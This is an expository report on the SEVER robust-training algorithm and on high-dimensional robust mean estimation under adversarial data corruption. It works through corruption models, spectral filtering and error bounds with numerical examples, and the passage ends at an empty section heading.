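# SEVER and robust optimisation under arbitrary data corruption: the guarantees, and why they are hard to extend to deep neural networks

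## What does it mean for part of the training data to be arbitrarily corrupted?

SEVER is an algorithm for training machine-learning models on data of which some unknown part may be wrong in an unknown way. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a wrapper around an ordinary training procedure. It trains a model, looks for examples that jointly pull the model in one direction, removes some of them and trains again. The paper also proves a limit on the damage that bad data can do, which does not grow with the number of parameters in the model. Such a guarantee would be especially useful for deep neural networks, which have millions or billions of parameters, but the proof is hard to carry over to them. Any such proof covers a particular kind of bad data, and researchers in robust statistics, the field behind SEVER, have defined several kinds since the work of John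 Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s.

### Losses and gradients

Training a model means choosing its parameters, a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers, to make the average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(w)$ over the $n$ training examples small. The loss $f_i(w)$ measures how badly the model does on example $i$. The real goal is to make the clean population loss $\bar f(w)$ small, which is the expected loss on a fresh example from the clean distribution. The training average is close to $\bar f(w)$ when the data are clean and there are enough of them, but it may not be when some of the data are corrupted.

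The gradient of a loss is the vector of its $d$ slopes, one for each parameter. Training usually moves $w$ a small step against the gradient of the average loss. This gradient is the average of the per-example gradients $\nabla f_i(w)$, so a bad example can influence a model trained this way only through its share of that average.

This report's own toy example has ten flats, two of each size $x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5$, with one of each pair priced at $2x - 1$ and the other at $2x + 1$. The model has one parameter and predicts the price $wx$. With the squared loss $\frac12(wx - y)^2$, the per-example gradient is $x(wx - y)$, and the best fit is $w = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 220/110 = 2$. At $w = 2$ the ten gradients are $\pm1, \pm2, \pm3, \pm4, \pm5$, which sum to zero. Changing just one price, that of the most expensive flat, from 11 to 0 moves its gradient from $-5$ to $50$ and the average gradient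 from 0 to 5.5. Training then lowers $w$ to $1.5$, where the gradients balance again.

### Four models of corruption, and two from learning theory

In each model below, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples may be corrupted. The "adversary" stands for the worst corruption the model allows and need not be a person. A faulty sensor can do nearly as much damage. For the flats, let $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so that two of the ten rows may be corrupted.

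**Random label noise** has no adversary. In its standard form for yes-or-no labels, each label flips independently with some probability below one half. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that many efficient learning algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy under such noise. Errors that don't depend on the content of the data tend to average out. For example, if the prices of a size-3 flat (5) and a size-4 flat (9) are swapped by chance, the fitted slope only moves from 2 to 1.96.

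In **corrupted supervision**, an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt but cannot change the inputs. *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) allows the adversary to know all the data and even the learning algorithm, and to set up to an $\varepsilon$ fraction of the labels to any valid values. A sensible adversary picks the two largest flats, since $x$ multiplies the error in the gradient, and sets both prices to zero, which lowers the slope to 1.09.

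**Huber contamination** corrupts the distribution rather than the sample. The learner draws its examples from a mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$, where $P$ is the clean distribution and the adversary picks $Q$ in advance. The adversary can corrupt both inputs and labels, but it never sees the sample and cannot choose which clean examples are replaced. If $Q$ always produces a flat of size 10 at price zero, and two such rows happen to replace the size-2 flats, the slope is 0.68.

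SEVER's theorem assumes **ε-corruption**, also called strong contamination. In this model, $n$ clean examples are drawn from the true distribution, and then an adversary inspects them and replaces any $\varepsilon n$ of them with whatever it likes. In this example, the adversary replaces the two size-5 flats, which raised the slope most, with the same two forgeries, and the slope drops to 0.46.

An adversary who can remove rows could also make the corruption harder to detect by deleting the more expensive flats of sizes 4 and 5 and inserting second copies of the cheaper ones. The slope falls only to 1.84, but every row in the resulting table describes a plausible flat, so checking rows one at a time will not reveal the corruption.

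Learning theory has its own names for two of these adversaries. In malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985 and Michael Kearns and Ming Li later analysed, a biased coin decides for each example in turn whether the adversary may replace it. The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones, so it is slightly stronger than Huber's. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) removes the coin and lets the adversary choose which examples to replace after seeing the whole sample. This adversary can also use its knowledge of the target function, the distribution and the algorithm. Nasty noise is the same as ε-corruption, apart from details about exactly how many examples are corrupted. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) explains that nasty noise reduces to malicious noise if the learner requests its examples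 one at a time, and that the extra power comes from seeing a batch before choosing which examples to corrupt.

| Model | Who picks the bad rows | What the adversary sees | What may change | Slope (clean: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | chance | no adversary | labels | 1.96 |
| Corrupted supervision | adversary | whole sample | labels | 1.09 |
| Huber contamination | chance | clean distribution only | whole rows | 0.68 |
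| Malicious noise | chance | earlier rows | whole rows | 0.68 (same forgeries) |
| ε-corruption / nasty noise | adversary | whole sample | whole rows | 0.46 |

The models in the table are not strictly ordered by strength, because neither corrupted supervision nor Huber's model contains the other. Corrupted supervision lets the adversary inspect the data and choose which rows to corrupt, which Huber's model does not, but Huber's model lets it forge inputs. ε-corruption, the strongest model, contains all the others, up to random fluctuation in the number of bad rows. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved their theorem for ε-corruption, but in their experiments they added bad points without removing good ones, which they describe as essentially Huber's setting.

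### What "agnostic" means here

"Agnostic" in the title of Liu and colleagues' paper means that they assume nothing about the form of the corruption and limit only its rate, $\varepsilon$. SEVER's guarantee is agnostic in the same sense. Both still rely on assumptions about the *clean* data. For instance, SEVER needs clean gradients that are not too heavy-tailed.

Agnostic learning, in the older sense of David Haussler and of Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, drops the assumption that the true function belongs to the learner's class of candidate functions. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal as an error close to that of the best candidate. That error is measured on the data distribution as it is, including any misfit with the candidates, whereas SEVER is judged on a clean distribution that its training data no longer faithfully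 represent. Many papers on agnostic learning explain the misfit intuitively as the work of an adversary who relabelled a fraction of otherwise well-behaved data. But the relabelling leaves the inputs unchanged and, in the original definition, happens before anyone draws a sample.

An agnostic guarantee assumes nothing about the corruption except its rate, but getting that rate even slightly wrong can matter a great deal. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) studied perhaps the simplest robust problem, deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample. They built cases in which a test tuned to a rate very slightly below the true one does little better than a coin toss, because its two error probabilities sum to nearly 1 as the sample grows.

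### Why ε must stay below one half

Suppose half the rows in a table of flats follow a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of ½. The true slope could be 2, with the second half forged by an adversary, or it could be ½, with the first half forged. The table is the same in both cases, so any algorithm that commits to one slope is wrong in one of them, and more data doesn't help. If fewer than half the rows are corrupted, the clean rows form a majority, which an algorithm can at least try to use. For data without a clean majority, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked for a list of answers instead of one, which they call list-decodable learning.

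Even when less than half the data is corrupted, accurate learning may be impossible. For yes-or-no classification under mild conditions, the lowest error a deterministic rule can achieve is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ under malicious noise and $2\varepsilon$ under nasty noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ these limits are 25% and 40%, and at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the limit for nasty noise reaches 50%, which is no better than random guessing. Randomised rules can do somewhat better. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* gives an equivalent form of the malicious-noise limit, in which error $\alpha$ is unattainable at any sample size once the noise rate reaches $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

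### Does it help the adversary to see the sample?

An *adaptive* adversary sees the sample before choosing its corruptions, while an *oblivious* adversary must choose them beforehand. This difference can determine whether the adversary controls the output of an unmodified algorithm. Blanc and colleagues describe a procedure that accepts a set of fair coin tosses if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can barely change the chance that the procedure accepts a large sample, but an adaptive one can count the heads and change a few tosses to make it accept or reject.

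*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that, for every type of corruption in the family above, any algorithm that works against the oblivious adversary can be converted into one that works against the adaptive adversary. The new algorithm takes a much larger sample, which the adversary corrupts, and runs the old algorithm on a small random part of it. The adversary can tailor its corruption to the large sample, but it can't predict which part will be chosen. The 2021 paper had already proved the result for additive corruption and for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through estimates of averages and work against the adaptive adversary without any change.

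The proof must handle adaptive attacks that no single oblivious adversary can reproduce, because an oblivious adversary must fix one distribution and draw from it independently. For example, with fair coins and $\varepsilon = \frac12$, an adaptive adversary can flip whichever face is rarer, so that the sample is all heads or all tails with equal probability. A random choice between two oblivious adversaries can produce the same pattern, and an algorithm that withstands each of them also withstands a random choice between them. Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every adaptive attack is close to such a mixture.

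To protect an algorithm that uses $n$ examples, Blanc and Valiant's equivalence theorem requires a sample of order $n^4$, times factors for the precision wanted and for the number of ways in which the adversary may alter one example. For $n = 1000$, the first factor alone is $10^{12}$. This is an upper bound, and many problems probably need fewer examples, but an adaptive adversary does sometimes make extra examples necessary. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues proved in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) that testing the mean of a Gaussian distribution can take more examples against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one, though they also found strong evidence that the gap disappears among computationally efficient algorithms. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025), Lechner, Bie and Kamath constructed a class of distributions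 that can be learned when an oblivious adversary adds points but not when an adaptive one does, however many examples the learner gets. They call their problem "somewhat contrived", and it does not contradict Blanc and Valiant's result because it uses an infinite domain, whereas the sample size in Blanc and Valiant's theorem grows with the logarithm of the number of possible data points.

In the two-distribution problem of Vallinayagam and colleagues, an adaptive adversary at rate $\varepsilon$ is about as strong as an oblivious one at a slightly higher rate. Huber contamination, which only adds points, is at least as hard at rate $2\varepsilon$, up to constant factors, as an adversary that both adds and removes points at rate $\varepsilon$. But the same paper shows that a small difference in $\varepsilon$ can multiply the required sample size by a polynomial factor, so these comparisons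 don't show that the adversaries are equally hard to handle at the same rate.

The ability to remove clean examples matters more when computing time is limited. Blanc and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for learners that must work for any input distribution, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise, with a modest increase in error. For a fixed, known input distribution, the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The construction behind this result hides a key in the labels. A malicious adversary can only add a false copy of a key bit alongside a true one, and the learner can tell from the contradiction that the bit is unreliable. A nasty adversary can replace the true copy, so the learner sees no contradiction.

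None of this weakens SEVER's theorem, which already assumes an adaptive adversary that can remove data points. It does matter for methods whose proofs assume weaker adversaries. Those proofs can sometimes be extended to stronger adversaries, though usually with some tradeoff.

### What a guarantee looks like

A robustness guarantee bounds some error, such as the distance from the right parameters or the size of the clean gradient where training stops, by a function of $\varepsilon$, $d$ and $n$. Schematically,

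$$\text{error} \;\le\; A(d, n, \varepsilon) + B(\varepsilon, d),$$

where $A$ shrinks as the number of examples grows and $B$ does not. Mean estimation shows both parts. According to *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026), even an adversary that merely resamples a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points can force a shift of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon d/n}$, which fades with more data. The adaptive adversary forces a further term of order $\varepsilon$, which stays.

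For large models, the key question is whether $B$ depends on $d$. Liu and colleagues compare three bounds on the clean gradient: $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for a simple rule that discards the examples with the largest gradients, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for SEVER, and $\varepsilon$ for their own method when only labels are corrupt. Ignoring constants, for a small network with a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these bounds are 10, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively.

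However, only the error is dimension-free. The number of examples that Diakonikolas and colleagues require for their theorem's conditions to hold grows at least in proportion to $d/\varepsilon$ when the spread of the clean gradients is fixed. For the same million parameters and 1% corruption, with a spread of 1, this means a hundred million examples before including the logarithmic factor.

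## Why do simple ways of removing outliers fail in high dimensions?

Training uses the average gradient, which is the mean of $n$ vectors with $d$ entries each. When a fraction ε of the examples is corrupted, the core problem is to estimate that mean despite the corruption. The most obvious estimators have an error that grows with $\sqrt d$. SEVER avoids that growth by using a method that researchers first developed for ordinary mean estimation.

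Outliers are easy to handle in one dimension. Suppose the clean points follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 2% of the points are bad. If we discard every point more than three standard deviations from the centre, the remaining bad points can move the average by only about 0.06. The median moves by less than 0.03, even if all the bad points lie on the same side.

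### An example in 10,000 dimensions

Now suppose we have a million points with 10,000 coordinates each. In the clean points, every coordinate is an independent standard Gaussian, so the true mean is the zero vector. The squared length of a clean point is a sum of 10,000 squared coordinates that average 1, so nearly all clean points lie between 97 and 103 from the origin. The adversary replaces 2% of the points with copies of $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. This point has length exactly 100, and each of its coordinates is one standard deviation from the mean, so neither its length nor any single coordinate looks unusual. But the copies move the sample mean by 0.02 in every coordinate, a total distance of $0.02 \times 100 = 2$. Without corruption, the sample mean would be off by only about $\sqrt{d/n} = 0.1$.

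The clean points are just as long as the bad ones, but they point in all directions and mostly cancel out. Bad points of length 100 in random directions would cancel out too, moving the mean by only about 0.014, so there would be no need to remove them, even though nobody could reliably tell them from clean points. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) start their survey, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, from the observation that a robust method only has to deal with outliers that pull in roughly the same direction.

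### How the simple rules do on it

The first rule to try is removing points that are too far away. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) considers removing every point longer than $2\sqrt d$ and averaging the rest, and finds an error of order $\sqrt{d/n} + \varepsilon\sqrt d$. In the example, the cutoff is 200 and the bad points have length 100, so the rule removes none of them and the error stays at 2. The adversary could nearly double the error by moving the bad points out to just under 200. A stricter cutoff doesn't help, because one low enough to remove points of length 100 would also remove about half the clean data.

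The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. In the example, each of these medians moves by only 0.0256, but across 10,000 coordinates the shifts combine to a distance of 2.56, which is worse than the plain average. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. It handles very distant outliers well because every data point pulls on it equally hard, however far away it is, but that makes little difference here, and it moves by 2.04. Diakonikolas and Kane give a worst-case error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for both medians, even with unlimited data.

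Another common rule removes points that have no close neighbours. In the example, this would remove clean points and keep the bad ones. A clean point is typically about 141 from any other point, clean or bad, whereas the bad points all sit in the same place. The adversary can scatter the bad points to avoid making identical copies, which are easy to spot. If random noise makes up half of each bad point's squared length, the bad points are about 100 apart, still closer together than the clean points, and they still move the mean by 1.4.

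RANSAC (random sample consensus) relies on drawing a random subset that contains no outliers. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out in the SEVER paper that fitting a $d$-dimensional model takes at least $d$ points, so this works only if the corrupted fraction is at most of order $1/d$. A mean can be estimated from fewer points, but the average of $m$ clean points is off by about $\sqrt{d/m}$. The plain average already has an error of 2, so $m$ must exceed 2,500 to improve on it. A random subset of that size contains no bad points with probability $0.98^{2500}$, or about 1 in $10^{22}$.

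### The Tukey median works but is too slow

The data still contain enough information to estimate the mean accurately. Along any single direction, the median of the projected points is accurate to order $\varepsilon$. A vector that agrees with these medians in *every* direction is therefore within order $\varepsilon$ of the true mean, whatever the dimension. John Tukey used this idea in the 1970s to define a median for data with many coordinates.

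There are infinitely many directions to check, and computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that checks only a finite grid of directions, but its running time grows like a power of $2^d$. For $d = 10{,}000$, $2^d$ has more than 3,000 digits.

Tukey, Huber and their successors found many provably robust estimators, but for decades the good ones were hard to compute in high dimensions and the fast approximations lost accuracy. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) quotes Huber, who thought in 1997 that none of the then-recent techniques would be practical even for a medium-sized regression problem, with a matrix of about 2,000 by 50.

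### Outliers that move the mean also raise the variance

The solution was to stop judging points one at a time and look at the variance of the whole set. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\delta$ in the direction of some unit vector $v$. Those points must then lie an average of $\delta/\varepsilon$ from the true mean along $v$. The average of their squared distances is at least the square of this average, so they add at least about

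$$\varepsilon \cdot \left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance along $v$. In the example this is $2^2/0.02 = 200$. The exact calculation, which measures distances from the shifted mean, gives a total variance of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 100^2 = 0.98 + 196 \approx 197,$$

where clean data would have a variance of 1. So the attack is hard to see in the length of any point or in any single coordinate, but it is very obvious in the variance along the right direction.

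The covariance matrix of the points determines their variance in every direction, and its top eigenvector is the direction of largest variance. Computing this eigenvector is standard and avoids the search through exponentially many directions needed for the Tukey median.

Conversely, if the variance of the corrupted data is at most a constant times $\sigma^2$ in every direction, then $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ is at most of order $\sigma^2$, so $\delta$ is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. The adversary can also shift the mean by deleting clean points, but if the clean variance is at most $\sigma^2$, deleting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them shifts the mean of the rest by at most about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. Neither bound depends on the dimension $d$. We can compute the largest variance of the corrupted data in any direction without knowing which points are bad, so a small value certifies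 that the sample mean is accurate.

For this to hold, the clean sample must be what Diakonikolas and Kane call stable, meaning that its mean and its variance in every direction stay close to their true values after any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sample is removed. They note that every known algorithm for robust mean estimation uses this condition or a variant of it. When the clean distribution has bounded covariance, a sample of order $d/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, is stable with high probability.

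### Two algorithms from 2016

Two groups independently turned this into efficient algorithms in 2016. An earlier algorithm, by Klivans, Long and Servedio in 2009, removed outliers along the top eigenvector to learn linear classifiers under malicious noise, but its error still grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, pointed out that the top eigenvector can differ from the direction in which the outliers shift the mean. In the running example, the adversary could put 0.2% of the points at distance 100 along one axis, half on each side, and the other 1.8% at distance 30 along a second axis, all on one side. The variance is about 21 along the first axis and 17 along the second, so the top eigenvector points along the first. But the outliers on the first axis cancel out, so the mean shifts only along the second axis,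 by 0.54.

Their algorithm therefore keeps many directions instead of one. It first discards very distant points, then splits the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. In the low-variance half it uses the ordinary mean, which is accurate enough there. It repeats the procedure on the high-variance half until one dimension remains, where it takes the median. For Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, the error is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log d}$. For $d = 10{,}000$, this reduces the dimension-dependent factor from $\sqrt d = 100$ to about 3.

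Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, removed the dependence on $d$ altogether. One of their two methods uses convex programming to find a weight for each point such that the variance is small in every direction. The other, the filter, removes points along the top eigenvector and then recomputes it. Repeating these steps also handles the misleading case above, because once the points on the first axis are gone, the second axis has the largest variance.

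In the original analysis, convex programming needed fewer samples than the filter, but it relied on the ellipsoid method, which is very slow in practice. The filter needs only eigenvector computations. In their 2017 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that the filter also works with a nearly optimal number of samples, and extended it to any distribution with bounded covariance.

### The filter, step by step

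The 2017 filter for clean data with variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction works as follows.

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction $v$ in which the variance is largest.
3. If the variance along $v$ is at most $9\sigma^2$, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along $v$, and let $M$ be the largest of these distances. Draw a random number $Z$ between 0 and 1 with probability density $2z$, remove every point at distance $ZM$ or more, and return to step 1.

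With this density, a point at distance $aM$ along $v$ is removed with probability $a^2$, so the chance of removal is proportional to the squared distance, and the farthest point is always removed.

The filter is randomised because bounded covariance allows a few clean points to be very far out, so no fixed cutoff is safe. It will remove some clean points, but on average it removes more bad ones. The expected number of points it removes from any group is proportional to the group's total squared distance along $v$. When the variance is far above what clean points can produce, the bad points must account for most of the squared distance across the dataset. Since there are only $\varepsilon n$ bad points to remove, the filter removes only on the order of $\varepsilon n$ clean points over all its rounds, with high probability.

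In the example, the sample mean lies 2 from the origin along $v$, so the bad points are 98 away from it, and the clean points have an average squared distance from it of $1 + 2^2 = 5$. The bad points contribute 192 of the total variance of 197. They all lie at the maximum distance, so the first round removes all 20,000 of them, and in more than 99 runs out of 100 it removes no clean points. The variance falls back to about 1, the filter stops, and the error returns to about 0.1.

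A more careful adversary would keep the variance just below the threshold. It could take 20,000 clean points and shift each by 20 in the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction to just under 9 and moves the mean by 0.4. The filter then stops immediately and removes nothing. An error of 0.4 is several times the error without corruption, but it would be no larger in a million dimensions, where the distance rule could be off by 20 or more.

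### Does it work in practice?

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the 2017 filter on Gaussian data with 10% corruption in 100 to 400 dimensions. The errors of the plain average, removal by distance, the geometric median and RANSAC all grew with the dimension, as the theory predicts. The method of Lai and colleagues did much better, and the filter's error was almost the same as from averaging only the clean points. The tests used plenty of data, with $10d/\varepsilon^2$ points, or 400,000 in 400 dimensions.

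A straightforward implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers in realistic settings because its thresholds were too conservative. For Gaussian data, the 2017 version adjusts the cutoff until the number of points removed is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected number of outliers. This works well but requires a decent estimate of $\varepsilon$.

The same paper tested the approach on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. An earlier study had found that plotting these data along their two directions of greatest variation roughly reproduces a map of Europe. Adding a small number of artificial points ruined the map. Removing distant points did not restore it, but a version of the filter designed for covariances largely did. However, the filter also removed data from some real people, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey,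 and the paper argues that any robust method would treat them as outliers. That seems right, but it is a drawback of the approach, because the filter uses only the geometry of the points, and a small genuine group can have the same geometry as an attack.

### Why the error cannot be smaller than √ε

When the covariance bound is all that is known about the clean data, the filter's error of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ is the best possible, up to a constant. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that this is because two distributions that differ in only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their mass can still have quite different means if that fraction lies far out in the tail.

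For example, suppose the clean data follow one of two distributions on the number line. Distribution A always gives 0. Distribution B gives $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The variance of B is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$, so both distributions satisfy the bound. The mean of A is 0 and the mean of B is $\varepsilon \cdot \sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon = \sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$.

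If the data come from B, the adversary can replace all the non-zero values with zeros, which gives exactly the sample that A would have produced. (By chance there may be too many non-zero values to replace, but making them slightly less probable in B fixes this.) Any estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so its error is at least $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon/2$ in one of them. More data or computing time doesn't help. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 1$, the rare value is about 7, the two means are 0.14 apart, and the unavoidable error is 0.07.

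### What stronger assumptions buy

This construction needs clean points seven standard deviations out that contribute a large part of the mean. Gaussian data have almost no such points. Deleting the largest 2% of a standard Gaussian sample moves its mean by only 0.05, compared with 0.14 for distribution B. Assuming light tails therefore allows smaller errors. The table shows the best possible rates and their values at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 1$, ignoring constants. "Sub-Gaussian" means that the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

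| Assumption about the clean data | Best possible error | At ε = 2% | Does an efficient algorithm reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.14 | yes |
| Known covariance, bounded fourth moments | $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ | 0.053 | yes |
| Known covariance, sub-Gaussian tails | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | 0.040 | yes |
| Known covariance, Gaussian | $\varepsilon$ | 0.020 | only if the adversary just adds points |

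In the Gaussian case, efficient algorithms for ε-corruption reach an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, and there is evidence that they cannot do better. Diakonikolas and Kane cite a proof that statistical-query algorithms need more than polynomial time to improve on this.

For methods that look for excess variance, knowing the covariance matters as much as light tails do. If the clean variance is known to be exactly 1, even a small excess is suspicious. But if it is only known to be at most 1, it may be 0.5 in some direction, and the adversary can add another 0.5 there without exceeding the bound. By the $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ rule, that is enough to move the mean by $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.5} = 0.1$. When the covariance is unknown, the estimator in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n} + \sqrt\varepsilon$. For Gaussian data,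 Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) brought the error back to order $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, by robustly estimating the covariance as well. But this requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ points, or about 250 billion in the running example, before constants and logarithmic factors.

Sum-of-squares methods partly overcome the problem of an unknown covariance when the data are not Gaussian. They express the search for a well-behaved subset of the data as polynomial constraints, then relax them into a hierarchy of semidefinite programs, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices. This lets them use higher moments as well as the variance, which brings the error below $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for many distributions. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) applies them to a different problem, corruption rates close to one half.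 The methods are computationally demanding because the programs grow quickly with the dimension and the order of the moments. In 2017 Diakonikolas and colleagues judged that even the simpler semidefinite programs proposed for a related problem were infeasible to solve for matrices with more than about a hundred dimensions.

Spectral methods have since become much faster, and *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) gives an algorithm that reaches the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate in time nearly proportional to the size of the data. Bounded covariance is also the more realistic assumption for gradients, because their covariance is unknown and changes with the parameters, and there is no general reason for them to be Gaussian. SEVER therefore uses the bounded-covariance filter, which produces the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in its error bound.

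## How does SEVER work, and how did it do in its own experiments?

The 2017 filter works on a fixed set of points, but gradients change whenever the parameters change. Training on corrupted data also produces parameters that the adversary has influenced. SEVER still runs ordinary training to the end, then applies the filter to the gradients at the final parameters.

### What a successful attack looks like after training

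Training stops where the average gradient is close to zero. If bad examples have pulled the model away from the right answer, the clean gradients don't average to zero there, since training on the clean examples alone would have carried on. The bad examples must be holding the model in place by pulling the other way. Writing $g_{\text{good}}$ and $g_{\text{bad}}$ for the average clean and average bad gradient,

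$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g_{\text{good}} + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{bad}} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_{\text{bad}} = -\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\, g_{\text{good}}.$$

With 2% corruption, the average of the bad gradients is 49 times as long as the average of the clean ones. The same effect appears in the table of flats, where changing one price to zero lowered the fitted slope from 2 to 1.5. At that slope, the forged row has a gradient of 37.5. The other nine gradients sum to −37.5, and the largest in magnitude is −12.

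As in the example with 10,000 dimensions, large gradients do little harm if they cancel out. SEVER therefore looks for gradients that are both large and systematically aligned.

### The algorithm

SEVER takes the training examples, a base learner, and a number $\sigma$ that bounds the standard deviation of the clean gradients in every direction.

1. Train the base learner on the remaining examples to get parameters $w$.
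2. Compute the gradient $\nabla f_i(w)$ of each remaining example and subtract the average gradient $\hat\nabla$. The results are the rows of the gradient matrix.
3. Find the top singular vector $v$ of this matrix, which is the direction in which the centred gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((\nabla f_i(w) - \hat\nabla)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. If the mean score is at most $12\sigma^2$, return $w$ and stop.
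6. Otherwise draw a threshold $T$ uniformly between 0 and the largest score, remove every example with a score of $T$ or more, and go back to step 1.

The mean score is the variance of the gradients along $v$, so steps 3 to 6 are the same as the 2017 filter, except that 12 replaces 9. A uniform threshold on the squared distance is equivalent to the earlier random cutoff on the distance. The filter always removes the example with the largest score, so the loop ends after at most $n$ rounds.

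SEVER only requires the base learner to return an approximate critical point, meaning parameters from which no small permitted step lowers the average loss faster than a stated rate. The learner can find these parameters by any method, such as gradient descent or a formula that solves linear regression directly, because SEVER computes the gradients itself afterwards.

### A worked example

Suppose the model has one parameter, $w$, and the loss on a value $x$ is $\frac12(w-x)^2$, so training returns the mean of the data. Of 100 values, 98 are clean (49 are 0 and 49 are 2), and an adversary has set each of the other two to −49. The clean mean is 1, but the mean of all the data is 0, so training returns $w = 0$.

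The gradient of each example is $w - x$. At $w = 0$, the clean gradients are 0 or −2 in equal numbers and the two bad ones are +49. They average to zero, so training has no reason to go on. But their variance is

$$\frac{49\cdot 2^2 + 2\cdot 49^2}{100} = 49.98,$$

whereas the clean gradients have a variance of 1 around their own mean. With $\sigma = 1$ the limit is 12, so the filter acts.

SEVER draws $T$ uniformly between 0 and $49^2 = 2401$. The filter always removes both bad examples, because they have the maximum score. The 49 clean examples with gradient −2 each have a score of 4, so the filter removes them only if $T$ is 4 or below, which has a probability of 4/2401, or about 1 in 600. In that case, it removes all 49, and the final answer is 0 instead of 1. Otherwise, SEVER retrains on the 98 clean values and gets $w = 1$. The gradients are now +1 and −1, the mean score is 1, and SEVER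 stops.

A more careful adversary would set the two bad values to −22.5. Training then returns 0.53, and the mean score is 11.8, just under the limit of 12, so SEVER stops after one round without removing anything. Clean data alone could not have such a large variance with $\sigma = 1$, but the proof uses the gap between $\sigma^2$ and $12\sigma^2$ to show that whenever the filter acts, it removes on average at least as many bad examples as clean ones.

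### The stopping rule in the paper

Unlike step 5, the paper's pseudocode stops when the *sum* of the scores is at most $c\cdot\sigma$ for some constant $c > 1$. This must be a misprint, because the sum grows with the number of examples even if all are clean, and the scores are squared gradients while $\sigma$ is not squared.

The proof uses the mean score. Diakonikolas and colleagues give its threshold in one place as $12\sigma$, but a later step requires $6\sigma^2$ to be at most half the mean score, so the threshold should be $12\sigma^2$. In the example above, the scores sum to 98 after retraining, so with $c = 12$ the rule printed in the pseudocode would require more filtering. Since all 98 scores equal 1, any threshold between 0 and 1 would then make SEVER delete the entire clean dataset.

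### The version that the experiments tested

The experiments used a simpler version of SEVER that always runs for $r$ rounds and removes the highest-scoring fraction $p$ of the examples in each round. It omits the random threshold and the stopping rule, both of which the proof needs. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that this version worked well in practice.

Unlike the full algorithm, the simpler one doesn't require the user to know $\sigma$, which is hard to estimate for gradients. However, a sensible choice of $p$ depends on $\varepsilon$, which the full algorithm never uses directly. In the experiments, $p$ was set using the true corruption rate. For classification, the tested version also centres the gradients and removes examples separately within each class, which improved the results.

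### Filtering at every step instead

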